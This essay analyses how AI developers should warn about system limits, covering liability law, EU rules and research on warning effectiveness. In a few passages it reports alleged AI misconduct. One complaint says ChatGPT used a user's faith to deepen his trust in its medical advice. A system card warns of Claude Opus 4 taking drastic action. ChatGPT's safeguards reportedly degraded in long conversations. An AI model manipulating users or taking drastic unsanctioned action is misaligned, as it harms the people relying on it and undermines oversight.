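> This app can miss skin cancer. We tested it on phone photographs of 50 melanomas in adults, and it gave the result "no concern" for 11 of them. Untreated melanoma can be fatal. If a spot is new, changing or bleeding, see a doctor whatever the result. Do not use this app on anyone under 18 or on a spot under a nail. We have not tested it on phone photographs of either, and it could miss a melanoma without indicating that its result is uncertain. Ask a doctor to look instead.

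Only the first paragraph has a number, because the second covers untested conditions. Both paragraphs give readers something to do. The developer left out the perfect score on 30 clinic photographs of children because a parent would probably take it as reassurance about a phone photograph. That result belongs in the full instructions, along with the confidence intervals.

The developer also had to choose between two true figures. The first was that the app missed 11 of 50 melanomas. For the second, suppose users photograph 100,000 spots, of which 500 are melanomas, and the app correctly clears 80% of the harmless ones. At the same miss rate, it would miss 110 melanomas and clear 79,600 harmless spots, so only about one "no concern" result in 725 would be wrong, which sounds far safer.

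The lower figure depends heavily on who uses the app. If a spot looks suspicious enough to have a 10% chance of being melanoma, a "no concern" result lowers that chance to about 1 in 34. People with such spots most need the warning, and a figure averaged over all users would mislead them. The count of missed melanomas is safer to print, because it describes how well the app finds cancer. Some readers may still misread it as meaning that 11 in 50 "no concern" results are wrong, so the developer should test the wording on people before release.

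### Would a full list bury the important warnings?

If a developer wrote a paragraph like these for every weak spot it found, few people would read them all. In *Cotton v. Buckeye Gas Products* (1988), a case about a worker burned by propane, a federal appeals court observed that each extra item "dilutes the punch of every other item". The court also recognised that this effect is easy to overlook after an accident, when the injured person needs to point to only one missing sentence. Lawyers therefore have a reason to add warnings and little reason to remove any. Article 13 requires instructions to be both "concise" and "complete", and these aims can conflict in the same way.

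The objection justifies ranking warnings, but not replacing them with a disclaimer. Since 2006, the FDA has required labels for new prescription drugs to open with about half a page of highlights, followed by the full details. An AI developer could rank a system's limits by how many users will encounter the condition, how much more often the system fails under it, how serious the harm is and whether users would notice the danger themselves. For the skin-spot app, the warning about phone photographs comes first, because nearly everyone takes them and the app misses about a fifth of the melanomas in them. A note that the app runs slowly on old phones can stay in the manual.

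Unlike a printed label, software can show each warning only to the people it concerns. If the app asks for the patient's age and the location of the spot, a 50-year-old with a mole on the arm doesn't need to see the warnings about children and nails. Even so, a developer that moves a limit to the manual may still have to defend that choice to a jury, and records of how it ranked the limits would help.

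### Do compulsory warnings infringe free speech?

In the United States, the First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as to silence them. Courts give the government more room to require factual disclosures in commerce. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a lawyer had advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to add that they might still owe court costs. A state can compel "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms of a service if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

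*CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019) applied this test to a technology warning. Berkeley made shops tell customers that carrying a connected phone in a pocket or bra might expose them to more radio-frequency radiation than federal guidelines allow. The wireless industry's trade association objected that the notice would frighten people about a safe product. The Ninth Circuit refused to block the rule, because the statements were literally true and public health was a sufficient reason for them. One judge dissented, arguing that the notice as a whole was misleading.

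Companies have had more success challenging warnings about disputed harms. In *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023), the Ninth Circuit rejected a cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate because most regulators did not share the view behind it. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2024), the Fifth Circuit blocked Texas from requiring pornography sites to display warnings about addiction and brain development. In *NetChoice v. Weiser* (2025), a federal judge in Colorado temporarily blocked a law requiring notices about social media's effects on young users' health.

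These rulings favour warnings about measured failures. Statements such as "It answered 'no concern' for 11 of 50 melanomas" and "we have not tested phone photographs of children" give facts about the developer's own product and testing, without requiring the company to take a side in a scientific dispute. A statement that a companion chatbot is not human is also easy to defend. California's line about unsuitability for some minors is easier to challenge because it comes closer to an opinion about a contested harm, although it is so heavily qualified that a company would struggle to call it false.

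A long warning is also harder to defend in court. In *American Beverage Association v. San Francisco* (2019), the Ninth Circuit blocked a health warning that had to fill 20% of advertisements for sugary drinks, because the city had not shown that the warning needed to be that large. A state that required a chatbot to attach a full list of limits to every answer would invite the same challenge. The chatbot's developer could also argue that the answers are protected speech, a question that Judge Conway left open in *Garcia*. A short factual notice beside medical answers, with a link to the details, would be much easier to defend.

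## Who must be warned, and when the warning must be renewed

The developer of the skin-spot app deals with families directly, so it can put a warning on the result screen. But many AI systems reach people through other organisations. Suppose the developer also licenses its model to a software firm, which builds it into a program for family doctors. A doctor photographs a child's spot with a phone, the program returns "no concern", and the doctor tells the parent only that the spot looks fine. The developer knows that nobody has tested the model on phone photographs of children, but the parent will find out only if the developer tells the software firm, the firm tells the doctor, and the doctor tells the parent. If each of them passes the warning on 80% of the time, it reaches the parent only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 51%).

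Some people at risk never get a warning they could use. A hospital patient with sepsis doesn't see the score a model assigns, and Naibel Benavides Leon could not have known that the approaching Tesla was on Autopilot. A warning protects such people only if it changes what the doctor or the driver does.

In US law, every company in the supply chain generally has a duty to warn of the dangers of what it supplies. But a supplier can sometimes meet that duty by warning another company or a professional, and it need not warn experts of dangers they should already know about.

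### Relying on a customer to pass the warning on

Section 388 of the Second Restatement requires a supplier to take reasonable care to tell users about a danger they are unlikely to recognise. Under comment n, telling only the next company in the chain is enough if the supplier can be reasonably sure that the information will reach the people who need it.

In *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc.* (2016), the Supreme Court of California turned this comment into a two-part defence. William Webb, a warehouseman and truck driver, had handled Johns-Manville's cement pipe in the 1970s and later developed a fatal cancer. The pipe contained traces of crocidolite, the most toxic form of asbestos, and Special Electric had brokered crocidolite sales to Johns-Manville. Special Electric argued that it did not need to warn Johns-Manville about asbestos because Johns-Manville was the country's largest maker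 of asbestos products.

The court held that a supplier must prove that it adequately warned its customer, or that it knew the customer was or should have been aware of the specific danger. It must also prove that it actually and reasonably relied on the customer to warn others. Whether reliance is reasonable depends on how grave the risk is, how likely the customer is to pass the warning on, and whether the supplier could feasibly have warned users itself.

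Special Electric had not established either part. Johns-Manville knew about asbestos in general, but there was no evidence that it knew how much worse crocidolite was, and a Special Electric salesperson had told customers that crocidolite was safer. Nor was there evidence that Special Electric had relied on Johns-Manville to warn anyone. The court upheld the jury's verdict, which assigned 18% of the fault to Special Electric and 49% to Johns-Manville.

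A hospital that is expert in sepsis and knows in general that prediction models make errors may still not know how a particular model performs on its own patients. The University of Michigan learned this about one sepsis model only by testing the model on its own records. A court might expect a large hospital with its own data scientists to run such a test, but could hardly expect it of a small clinic.

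A software firm's engineers may likewise know that language models invent facts but not which drug names this model confuses, and the minimum documentation under the EU's AI Act need not include those names. The engineers would then lack the specific knowledge that *Webb* requires. A developer that has found such a failure should therefore tell the firm about it rather than rely on the firm's expertise.

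Two of the seven judges in *Webb* objected to letting a supplier rely on what its customer merely should have known. Chief Justice Tani Cantil-Sakauye pointed out that each company could then assume the next one should know of the danger, and nobody would warn anyone. The objection is especially strong for AI, because a developer can easily assume the deployer will test the system while the deployer assumes the developer already has.

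A developer that gives its customer a full warning must also have good reason to think that the customer will pass it on. The court noted that a manufacturer may hold back a warning that would make its product less attractive, and a pharmacy that advertises a chatbot has the same incentive. The developer could contractually require the pharmacy to display a notice in the chatbot, then open the chatbot to check for it.

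Direct warnings are also more feasible for language models than they were for asbestos. A raw-material supplier usually can't label another company's pipes, but a language model writes the text that the pharmacy's customer reads. Its developer could therefore train it to mention a serious limit when a question concerns one. The pharmacy might instruct the model to omit the warning, but the developer would at least have a way to reach people it has no other contact with.

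### When the user is an expert

A manufacturer need not warn experts about dangers that their training should have taught them. California's leading case on this "sophisticated user" rule is *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008). A certified air-conditioning technician heated pipes containing refrigerant, which released a harmful gas. The manufacturer was not liable because technicians had generally known of this danger for decades. The rule applies even if a particular technician never learned of the danger, because the test is what the trade generally knows.

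Few professions have that kind of shared knowledge about AI. Radiologists learn to read X-rays, but their training doesn't cover the failures of each model a hospital might buy, and an update can change those failures. The legal profession comes closer, because US courts have repeatedly penalised lawyers since 2023 for filing citations that chatbots made up. A developer could therefore argue that every lawyer should know that chatbots invent cases. That argument wouldn't cover a less familiar failure, such as reversing the outcome of a real case in a summary.

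### A model inside someone else's product

Suppliers of parts are also generally not liable for a finished product unless the part itself was defective or they helped to integrate it in a way that caused the defect. A version of this rule protects bulk suppliers of raw materials. In *Artiglio v. General Electric* (1998), a California appeals court held that a silicone supplier had no duty to warn people with breast implants. The court set four conditions for this protection: the material is not inherently dangerous, the supplier sells it in bulk to a sophisticated buyer, the buyer substantially changes it, and the supplier has only a limited role in the finished product.

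A developer that publishes a model for other companies to download might meet these conditions if a skilled firm retrains the model and runs it on the firm's own computers. A developer that hosts the model would struggle to meet the last two, because the software firm may add only a page of instructions and the developer's computers produce every answer.

In *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019), the US Supreme Court considered a case in which companies gave no warning because someone else would add the dangerous part. Manufacturers had sold the Navy pumps, blowers and turbines that needed asbestos to work. They delivered much of this equipment without asbestos, and the Navy added it later. Two veterans developed cancer, and their families sued the manufacturers.

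The court held, by six votes to three, that a manufacturer must warn about a part it didn't supply if its product requires the part, it knows or has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous in its intended uses, and it has no reason to believe that users will realise this. The majority rejected a broader rule that would have covered any part a customer might foreseeably add, because manufacturers would have to imagine countless combinations and users would receive too many warnings. It also rejected the manufacturers' view that a company never has to warn about such parts.

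A company that sells an app with a model built in must warn about the model even without *DeVries*, because the model is part of what it sells. The case matters more for software that requires the customer to supply a model. Suppose a hospital buys a program for summarising patient records and has to connect a language model of its choice. The program does nothing without one, so by analogy with *DeVries* its maker would have to warn that the summaries may omit an allergy. If the program worked on its own and the hospital merely chose to add a model, the maker would not have to give that warning.

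The majority also reasoned that the maker of a finished product usually knows more about its dangers than the maker of a part. With AI, the knowledge is more evenly split, since the program's maker knows that doctors will use the summaries to prescribe and the model's developer knows how often its model leaves things out. The court did not rule out a duty for makers of parts, and in this example it would make sense for both companies to have one.

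Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissenting, preferred the traditional rule that companies must warn only about their own products. He argued that sharing the duty weakens each company's incentive to warn, and he asked whether a seller of hot dog buns would have to warn about processed meat. The majority limited its rule to maritime law, so state courts can still follow the traditional rule, as California's Supreme Court had already done in *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012).

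### Doctors as learned intermediaries

A manufacturer of prescription drugs usually needs to warn only the doctor, but that warning must be adequate. Patients can't get the drug without a doctor, who weighs its risks against the individual patient's needs. A federal appeals court called the doctor a "learned intermediary" in *Sterling Drug v. Cornish* (1966), and Reed Smith's *One Headcount to Learned Intermediary Rule Them All* finds precedent for the rule in all fifty states.

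Many courts also apply the rule to medical devices. California's Supreme Court did so in *Himes v. Somatics* (2024), a case about electroconvulsive therapy. It held that even if a stronger warning from the manufacturer would not have changed the doctor's recommendation, a patient can prove causation by showing that the doctor would have passed the warning on and that a prudent person in the patient's position would then have refused the treatment.

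Courts have made exceptions when no doctor is really weighing the risks. In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), a man became paralysed after receiving a polio vaccine at a mass clinic, where nobody had assessed his case. In *MacDonald v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1985), Massachusetts required direct warnings for birth control pills, partly because women choose them more actively and may see a doctor only once a year. In *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1999), New Jersey added an exception for drugs that companies advertise to patients, though few other courts have followed it.

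The skin-spot app's developer couldn't use the rule against a family that downloaded the app, because no doctor was involved. It would have a stronger case in the family doctor's office if the doctor had received the warning about children and also examined the spot. Crowell & Moring's *Shifting Liability* cautions that companies may lose the defence if AI makes some decisions in place of doctors, for example by picking out normal scans that no doctor then reviews. Such a system resembles the mass vaccination clinic because no doctor makes the decision for each patient.

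AI could also weaken the rule for drug companies. Winston & Strawn's *A New Intermediary* notes that some medical AI tools let patients avoid speaking to a doctor altogether. If one of these tools chose the drug, the manufacturer's warning to doctors might not reach anyone who could weigh it.

The organization that buys a system may need the warning as well as the professional who uses it. The maker of a surgical robot argued in a Washington State case that warning the surgeon was enough. Justia's *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical Inc. (Majority and Dissent)* reports that the state's Supreme Court disagreed and required a warning to the hospital too, because the hospital had bought the robot and decided which surgeons could use it. A hospital that buys a diagnostic model makes similar decisions about who uses it and on which patients.

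### Dangers that come to light after the sale

A warning can be complete on the day of sale and inadequate a year later. Under section 10 of the Third Restatement, a seller is liable for failing to warn after a sale if a reasonable person in its position would have done so. Four conditions must all hold:

- The seller is aware, or ought to be, that its product could well injure people or damage property.
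- The seller can identify the people to warn and can reasonably assume that they are unaware of the risk.
- The seller can get the warning to them effectively, and they can act on it.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning.

The US District Court for the District of New Hampshire, in *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* (2012), applied these conditions to a golf car. Roderick Jenks was seriously injured when he fell off the back of one at a racetrack in 2006. Its maker, Textron, had put a warning on the dashboard, where a person riding on the back wouldn't see it. In 2003, a lawyer for the family of someone who had died in a similar fall had asked Textron to put a warning on the back. Textron's assistant general counsel asked for details but apparently told nobody else at the company. Textron knew which dealer owned the car because it had sold it to that dealer. The court predicted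 that New Hampshire would adopt section 10, and it let the plaintiffs present their evidence at trial.

Not every state accepts section 10. Judge Lally-Green of Pennsylvania's Superior Court declined to adopt it in *DeSantis v. Frick* (1999), a case about a worker who died after an industrial freezer from 1964 leaked ammonia. The industry had since developed safer equipment, and the manufacturer had not told its customers. The court held that Pennsylvania imposes a duty to warn after the sale only if the product was defective when sold, which section 10 does not require. Under Pennsylvania law, a seller that later discovers such a defect must still warn of it.

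If an AI app's model was bad at photographs of children from the start, the developer's duty to warn would continue even under Pennsylvania's approach. But if a phone update starts smoothing skin two years after the app's release, the developer could argue that the app had no defect when it was sold and that only the phones have changed.

Two other cases concern defective parts. In *Walton v. Avco* (1992), which Lally-Green describes, an engine maker discovered a defective oil pump and told the helicopter's manufacturer. The manufacturer didn't pass this on, a service company overhauled the engine without repairing the pump, and two people died in a crash. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that the helicopter manufacturer should have warned the owner. In *Great N. Ins. Co. v. Honeywell Int'l, Inc.* (2018), Minnesota's Supreme Court held that the maker of a motor in another company's ventilator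 had no post-sale duty to warn the ventilator's users of a fire hazard. By analogy, a model developer that discovers a new limit would tell the companies that use its model, and those companies would have to tell their customers.

### Products that the maker can change overnight

Identifying and reaching customers can be the hardest part of warning them after a sale, because people move and resell products such as golf cars. A developer whose users have accounts can show all of them a notice the next time they log in, at little cost. This makes the second, third and fourth conditions of section 10 much easier to meet, so a dispute is more likely to be about what the developer knew or should have known.

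Under the comments to section 10, constantly monitoring products in use is usually too burdensome to require, except for prescription drugs and devices. But a seller may have to investigate if it has reason to suspect a new danger. Software can make signs of a new danger easy to notice. Suppose the skin-spot app normally returns "no concern" for 90% of photographs, and the figure jumps to 96% in the week after a phone update. The developer doesn't know whether any of those people have melanoma, but it has good reason to investigate. If the app processes photographs only on the phone and sends nothing back, the developer may not see the jump.

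It is also unclear when an online service is "sold". OpenAI supplies ChatGPT again every time someone uses it. A plaintiff could therefore argue that the ordinary duty to warn applies to each new conversation, based on everything the company knows by then. If a court agreed, the plaintiff would not need to rely on section 10.

A seller that can change a product doesn't necessarily have a duty to change it. Section 11 of the Third Restatement makes a seller liable for failing to recall a product only if the government has ordered a recall or the seller has volunteered one and handled it carelessly. A court that treated a software update as a kind of recall could require a warning without requiring the update.

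An update can also make an earlier warning false. The warning that the skin-spot app missed 11 of 50 melanomas applies to one version of its model. A new version might miss 5 of the same 50 but do worse on dark skin. The developer would need to repeat its tests, rewrite the warning and tell every company that licenses the model, since those companies' own tests would also be out of date.

### Continuing duties in the EU

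EU law links a manufacturer's responsibility more closely to its control over the product. Under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a product remains within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply updates, itself or through someone else. Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably did not exist when they put the product on the market. Article 11 removes this defence if the defect comes from software within their control or from the lack of an update needed for safety. Under the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm caused by that behaviour.

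Under the directive, a developer whose app starts missing melanomas after a phone update could be liable for not fixing the app, even though the app itself had not changed. Telling users might not be enough, because a warning alone can't make a defective product safe. If a company builds a free, open-source model into its product, and the model was supplied outside a commercial activity, the company can be liable for a defect in the model, but the model's developer cannot.

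The AI Act adds duties to keep monitoring high-risk systems, but they will have no practical effect until the delayed rules for those systems apply. Article 72 requires developers to collect and analyse data on how a system performs throughout its life. Under Article 26, organisations that use the system must monitor it and tell the developer about risks. Article 73 requires developers to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days. If a developer finds that its system breaks the act's rules, it must correct or withdraw the system and inform the organisations using it.

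Most of this information goes from users to developers and regulators, and none of these provisions requires the developer to tell the patient. But under medical device law, a manufacturer that takes corrective action for safety reasons must send a notice to the device's users, who can include people at home.

### OpenAI's statement about long conversations

A limit that OpenAI disclosed after releasing ChatGPT is now relevant to the lawsuits over the product. On 26 August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. The same day, OpenAI wrote on its website, in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide but, after many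 messages, give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

The post identifies a condition and a failure, and the harm is easy to infer. But OpenAI did not say how long a conversation has to be or how often the safeguards fail, and it did not advise users to start a new chat. A person in the middle of a long conversation is also unlikely to read a blog post. The post mentions that ChatGPT suggests a break during very long sessions, but that suggestion is an instruction rather than a warning unless it gives the reason.

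Most of the conditions of section 10 seem to be met. OpenAI knew of the weakness, most users probably did not, the company could reach them on screen, and the possible harm was death. It is less clear that users could act on a warning. A teenager in crisis may be unable to, and a notice that safeguards weaken over time could show some users how to get around them. A parent is better placed to act, as Megan Garcia said she would have done. OpenAI announced in the same post that it would soon introduce parental controls, through which it could warn parents.

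The statement is useful to plaintiffs because it comes from the defendant. It supports their claim that the weakness was real, and the words "we have learned over time" suggest that OpenAI knew about it before August 2025. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* mentions the admission in its summary of the Raine case, along with the allegation that ChatGPT's safeguards failed to respond to the boy's suicidal thoughts. But the post does not include the date when OpenAI first knew, so the plaintiffs would need internal records to show that it knew before the boy died.

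OpenAI could try to keep its later improvements out of evidence. US courts often exclude evidence of repairs that a company made after an injury, so that companies are not afraid to make them. But California doesn't apply this exclusion to strict liability claims, and the exclusion wouldn't normally cover a plain statement that a weakness exists.

The limit has also changed since the post. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that OpenAI later put an updated model's reliability at over 95% in longer, more challenging conversations. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* announced further changes for risks that emerge gradually. A warning from August 2025 would now overstate the problem, but a model that is 95% reliable in such conversations could still fail in one of every twenty.

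A warning may also need repeating within a single conversation. Winters, the pastor suing OpenAI over a pulmonary embolism, alleges that ChatGPT's safety disclaimers diminished during more than a year of health advice. If so, he received fewer reminders of the risk as he came to rely more on the answers.

### System cards as evidence of what a company knew

Winters also relies on the system card for GPT-4o, the model he used. According to ArentFox Schiff's summary of his complaint, OpenAI acknowledged unresolved risks of "anthropomorphism and emotional overreliance" in the card, and so was on notice before he was injured. OpenAI published the card in August 2024, about two months after he says the advice began and eleven months before the embolism. He can therefore argue that the company should have warned him while he was still using the product.

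OpenAI can reply that the card describes the danger of becoming attached to a chatbot, not of receiving a wrong diagnosis, and *Anderson* requires a particular risk. The distinction is like the one between asbestos and crocidolite. Winters can answer that the two dangers were connected, because he alleges that the chatbot used his religious beliefs to strengthen his trust in its medical assessments.

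A system card can also help the developer. Under *Webb*, it could count as a warning to the companies that build on a model, if it is specific and they can reasonably find the relevant passage. For example, a firm that ignored Anthropic's advice about Claude Opus 4 taking drastic action, and gave the model broad access to its customers' computers, would find it hard to claim that it had not been warned. The card would be a much weaker defense against a claim by one of those customers, who had no reason to read it.

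Developers have a reason to write vaguer system cards if plaintiffs can quote them in court, but vagueness offers limited protection. A court can hold a manufacturer to an expert's knowledge regardless of what it has published, and plaintiffs can demand its internal test results before trial. A jury might also more readily forgive a company that published a limit in the wrong place than one that measured the limit and told nobody.

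## When warnings change what people do

A warning can reach the right person and satisfy a court without changing what that person does. Courts usually have to guess whether a warning affects behavior, but psychologists can measure this by giving people different warnings, or none, and counting how many act safely. They have done so since the 1980s with chemicals, broken doors, web browsers and hospital software.

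### The stages between a warning and an action

*Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) describes the Communication-Human Information Processing (C-HIP) model, which follows a warning from its source, through a channel, to a receiver. The receiver must notice the warning, understand it, believe it and feel motivated to act before any behaviour changes. *A Communication–Human Information Processing (C–HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace* (Conzola and Wogalter, 2001) adds that the process can stop at any of the stages in the receiver.

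The source, meaning whoever the warning seems to come from, affects how believable people find the message. A parent might take the skin-spot app's warning about children more seriously from a hospital than from the developer's lawyers. The channel is the medium, such as print, a screen or a voice. Wogalter and a different group of colleagues found in 1991 that adding a voice warning strongly and reliably increased compliance. A voice can also reach someone who is looking elsewhere, as George McGee was when he bent down for his phone.

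The parent then has to notice the warning and keep looking long enough to read it. Bold print, high contrast and colour help, while clutter around the warning makes it harder to find. The parent can still misunderstand a warning written in simple words. They could read "We have not tested the app on children" and conclude that the app is probably fine for children.

Experienced users are less likely to believe a warning, because people who know a product well tend to see less risk in it. A parent who has checked their own moles with the app for a year may understand the warning but doubt that it matters. Motivation depends on whether acting seems worth the trouble. The parent's behaviour changes only if they take the child to a doctor.

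Suppose that 90% of parents notice the warning, 50% of those read it, 80% of those understand it, 80% of those believe it, and 50% of those see a doctor. Then about 14% of all parents follow the warning. If the developer made the warning impossible to miss, the figure would rise to 16%. If instead a clinic made appointments so easy to get that 90% of the parents who believed the warning went, it would rise to 26%. Designers often work on getting warnings noticed because they control that stage, but more people may drop out at later stages.

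The stages don't always happen in order. Wogalter and colleagues note that a familiar warning can remind people of a known danger even if they no longer read it.

### The cost of complying

Wogalter also worked on some of the best-known experiments on motivation. *IE 2001 Product Recall* (2017) describes one from 1989, in which a sign warned that a door was broken and could cause injury. The sign had almost no effect unless there was another door a few feet away. In another study, signs about eye injuries in racquetball increased goggle use only when players could pick up a pair beside the court.

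In *Warning compliance*, McKenna (1988) gave people a chemistry task with a written warning to wear a mask and gloves. Fewer complied when it took more effort. The behaviour of just one other person in the room also raised or lowered compliance, regardless of the effort required. *Extending Knowledge of the Effects of Social Influence in Warning Compliance* (2000) reports the same pattern with actors who either used the protective equipment or ignored it, and reports that the majority in a larger group had a similar influence. A junior doctor who watches a senior one dismiss an AI system's warnings will probably learn to dismiss them too.

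The skin-spot app's advice to "see a doctor" is easier to follow for a family with a clinic down the road than for one that faces a three-month wait. The developer can't shorten the wait, but it could add a button that books an appointment or sends the photograph to a dermatologist.

### Placement and wording

The University Record's *Product warning labels* reports an experiment with a household product's label. Moving safety information from a separate warning section into the directions for use raised the share of people who read it from 48% to 82%. Replacing "use in a well-ventilated area" with "open a window" more than doubled the number who complied. A label with both changes produced six times the compliance of the original.

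A sixfold increase is large, but it also means that at most about one person in six had complied with the original label. The result doesn't settle where every warning should go. Wogalter and colleagues cite experiments that favour placing warnings before the instructions and others that favour placing them among the instructions. Both sets of findings support showing people the warning before they take the risky step.

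The meta-analysis *Do Product Warnings Increase Safe Behavior?* (Cox, Wogalter and colleagues, 1997) combined the results of experiments that compared people who saw a product warning with people who did not. Overall, warnings made safe behaviour more likely. But this result is an average over glues, tools and cleaning products, so a developer can't use it to predict how well a particular warning will work.

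### Twenty-five million browser warnings

Web browsers provide much better evidence about real use, because millions of people see the same warnings while trying to do something else. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) recorded responses to 25.4 million warnings in Google Chrome and Mozilla Firefox. Malware warnings appeared for sites that might install harmful software, phishing warnings for sites that might trick people into revealing passwords, and SSL warnings when the browser could not confirm that a connection was secure.

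Firefox users clicked through 7% of malware warnings, 9% of phishing warnings and 33% of SSL warnings. Chrome users clicked through 23%, 18% and 70%, respectively. Users therefore heeded five of the six warnings most of the time, which surprised security experts who had assumed that users ignore all warnings. Laboratory studies had reported click-through rates of 55% to 80% for an older Firefox SSL warning, partly because participants felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task.

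Part of the gap between the browsers may come from how often they repeated a warning. Firefox could save a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome warned again on every visit. Someone who heeded a warning about one site but visited another nine times despite the warnings would have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. False alarms may also matter, since nearly all the malware warnings were correct but many SSL warnings came from harmless errors in a site's setup.

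People decided quickly whether to heed Chrome's SSL warning. Of those who clicked through, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds, and 47% of those who turned back did so within 3.5 seconds. Users pressed "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of the warnings. A developer that puts an important limit behind a "learn more" link should expect almost nobody to read it.

### Safer behaviour without better understanding

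Google then tried to improve Chrome's SSL warning. In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues followed the standard advice to be brief, simple and specific. The old text described a certificate from an issuer the computer did not trust. The new text said that attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords, messages or credit cards. The researchers also gave the safe choice a bright blue button and hid the link to proceed behind the word "Advanced".

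In a 2014 field experiment, users heeded 30.9% of the old warnings, 32.1% of those with new text in the old layout, and 58.3% of those with both new text and a new layout. After Google released the new version to everyone, the rate rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% several months later, so novelty alone can't explain the improvement.

Understanding improved much less. The researchers asked survey respondents whether ignoring the error might give their computer malware or let a hacker read their email. The share who correctly chose the hacker rose from 37.7% to 49.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The new text didn't significantly improve respondents' knowledge of which data was at risk.

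The experiment can't show which part of the layout mattered most. Akhawe and Felt had found that an extra click did little to deter people. Chrome users bypassed malware warnings more often than Firefox users, even though it took two clicks in Chrome and one in Firefox. The blue button may have influenced people more than the hidden link, or people may have read both as a sign of what the browser recommended. Felt and colleagues also worried that some users might not realise they could proceed.

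It is acceptable for people to follow a warning they don't understand when one action is nearly always safe, such as leaving a suspicious website. This works less well for a chatbot, because avoiding every answer would make the product worthless. Users have to know which answers to check, and they can't learn that from a bright button. The skin-spot app is more like the browser, because seeing a doctor about a worrying spot is safe whether or not the parent understands how the model fails.

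### Habituation

Habituation, the decline in attention to a warning that people see repeatedly, begins almost at once. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, used functional magnetic resonance imaging to measure people's brain activity as they repeatedly viewed security warnings. Activity in the visual processing centres fell dramatically by the second viewing and kept falling. It fell less for "polymorphic" warnings, which change their appearance.

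In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues tracked the decline in attention by scanning the brains of 15 people and following their eye movements on five consecutive days. Each person saw 40 warnings four times a day. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the others varied in colour, symbol or animation. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to prevent a decline over the week. It declined more slowly for the warnings that varied.

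The scans measured attention, so the researchers ran a second experiment to measure behaviour. For three weeks, 102 students downloaded and ranked phone apps from a store the researchers had secretly built. The students had to reject any app that asked for certain permissions, such as permission to charge purchases to their credit card. One group always saw the same warning design, while the other saw changing designs. Both groups rejected 87% of the risky apps at the start, but after three weeks the first group rejected 55% and the second 76%.

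These students had passed a quiz on which permissions to refuse and had been told they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many risky apps. They saw only about five warnings a day. Users of an AI product have usually had no such training and may see its notice far more often, so a fixed disclaimer under every answer seems likely to lose its effect at least as fast. Varying the design slows this loss but doesn't stop it. Showing each warning only to the people it concerns should also help, because each person then sees fewer warnings.

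### Alerts that doctors override

Hospital software warns doctors when a prescription may be dangerous, for example because two drugs interact. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of such alerts. Doctors are experts, the alerts interrupt their work, and a mistake could kill a patient, so ignorance and failure to notice the alerts can't be the main reasons for the overrides.

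Many of the overrides are sensible. Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014), in *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, examined 157,483 alerts and found that clinicians had overridden 52.6% of them. Reviewers judged 53% of a sample of these overrides appropriate. The share was 92% for allergy alerts, many of which concerned reactions that did not matter for the patient, but only 12% for alerts about patients with weak kidneys. A hospital that looked only at the override rate would conclude that doctors were ignoring both kinds of alert, and would miss that the allergy alerts were the ones that needed fixing.

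The number of alerts also affects whether people act on them. In *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians and found that their likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder in the same patient visit. Patients who trigger many reminders also tend to have more complicated cases, so the reminders may not cause all of the decline.

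Sorting alerts by severity seems to help. *Tiering Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two hospitals that used the same drug information. One displayed every interaction the same way, and the other displayed serious ones more forcefully. Doctors accepted 29% of moderately severe alerts at the hospital that sorted them and 10% at the other. For the most severe interactions, the rates were 100% and 34%, but the software at the hospital that sorted alerts blocked those prescriptions, so the 100% doesn't show how doctors respond to a warning.

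### Why people stop checking a system that is usually right

Drug alerts interrupt a doctor who is making a decision, but an AI system often makes the decision itself and leaves a person to catch its mistakes. People are bad at catching mistakes when the system is usually right, a problem psychologists call automation complacency.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had people perform several flight tasks at once on a computer while automation monitored the engine gauges. The automation sometimes missed a fault. After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability, whether high or low, caught far fewer of the missed faults than people whose automation kept changing in reliability. When watching the gauges was their only task, people caught the faults very well. They could monitor the automation, but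 they turned to other work when it seemed not to need watching.

Skipping the checks that a warning recommends can be reasonable. Suppose an AI system that summarises patient records makes one serious error in every 200 summaries, and a doctor needs two minutes to check each one. The doctor would spend 400 minutes to find a single error. After a hundred summaries without a mistake, the next check feels like a waste of time, and usually it would find nothing serious.

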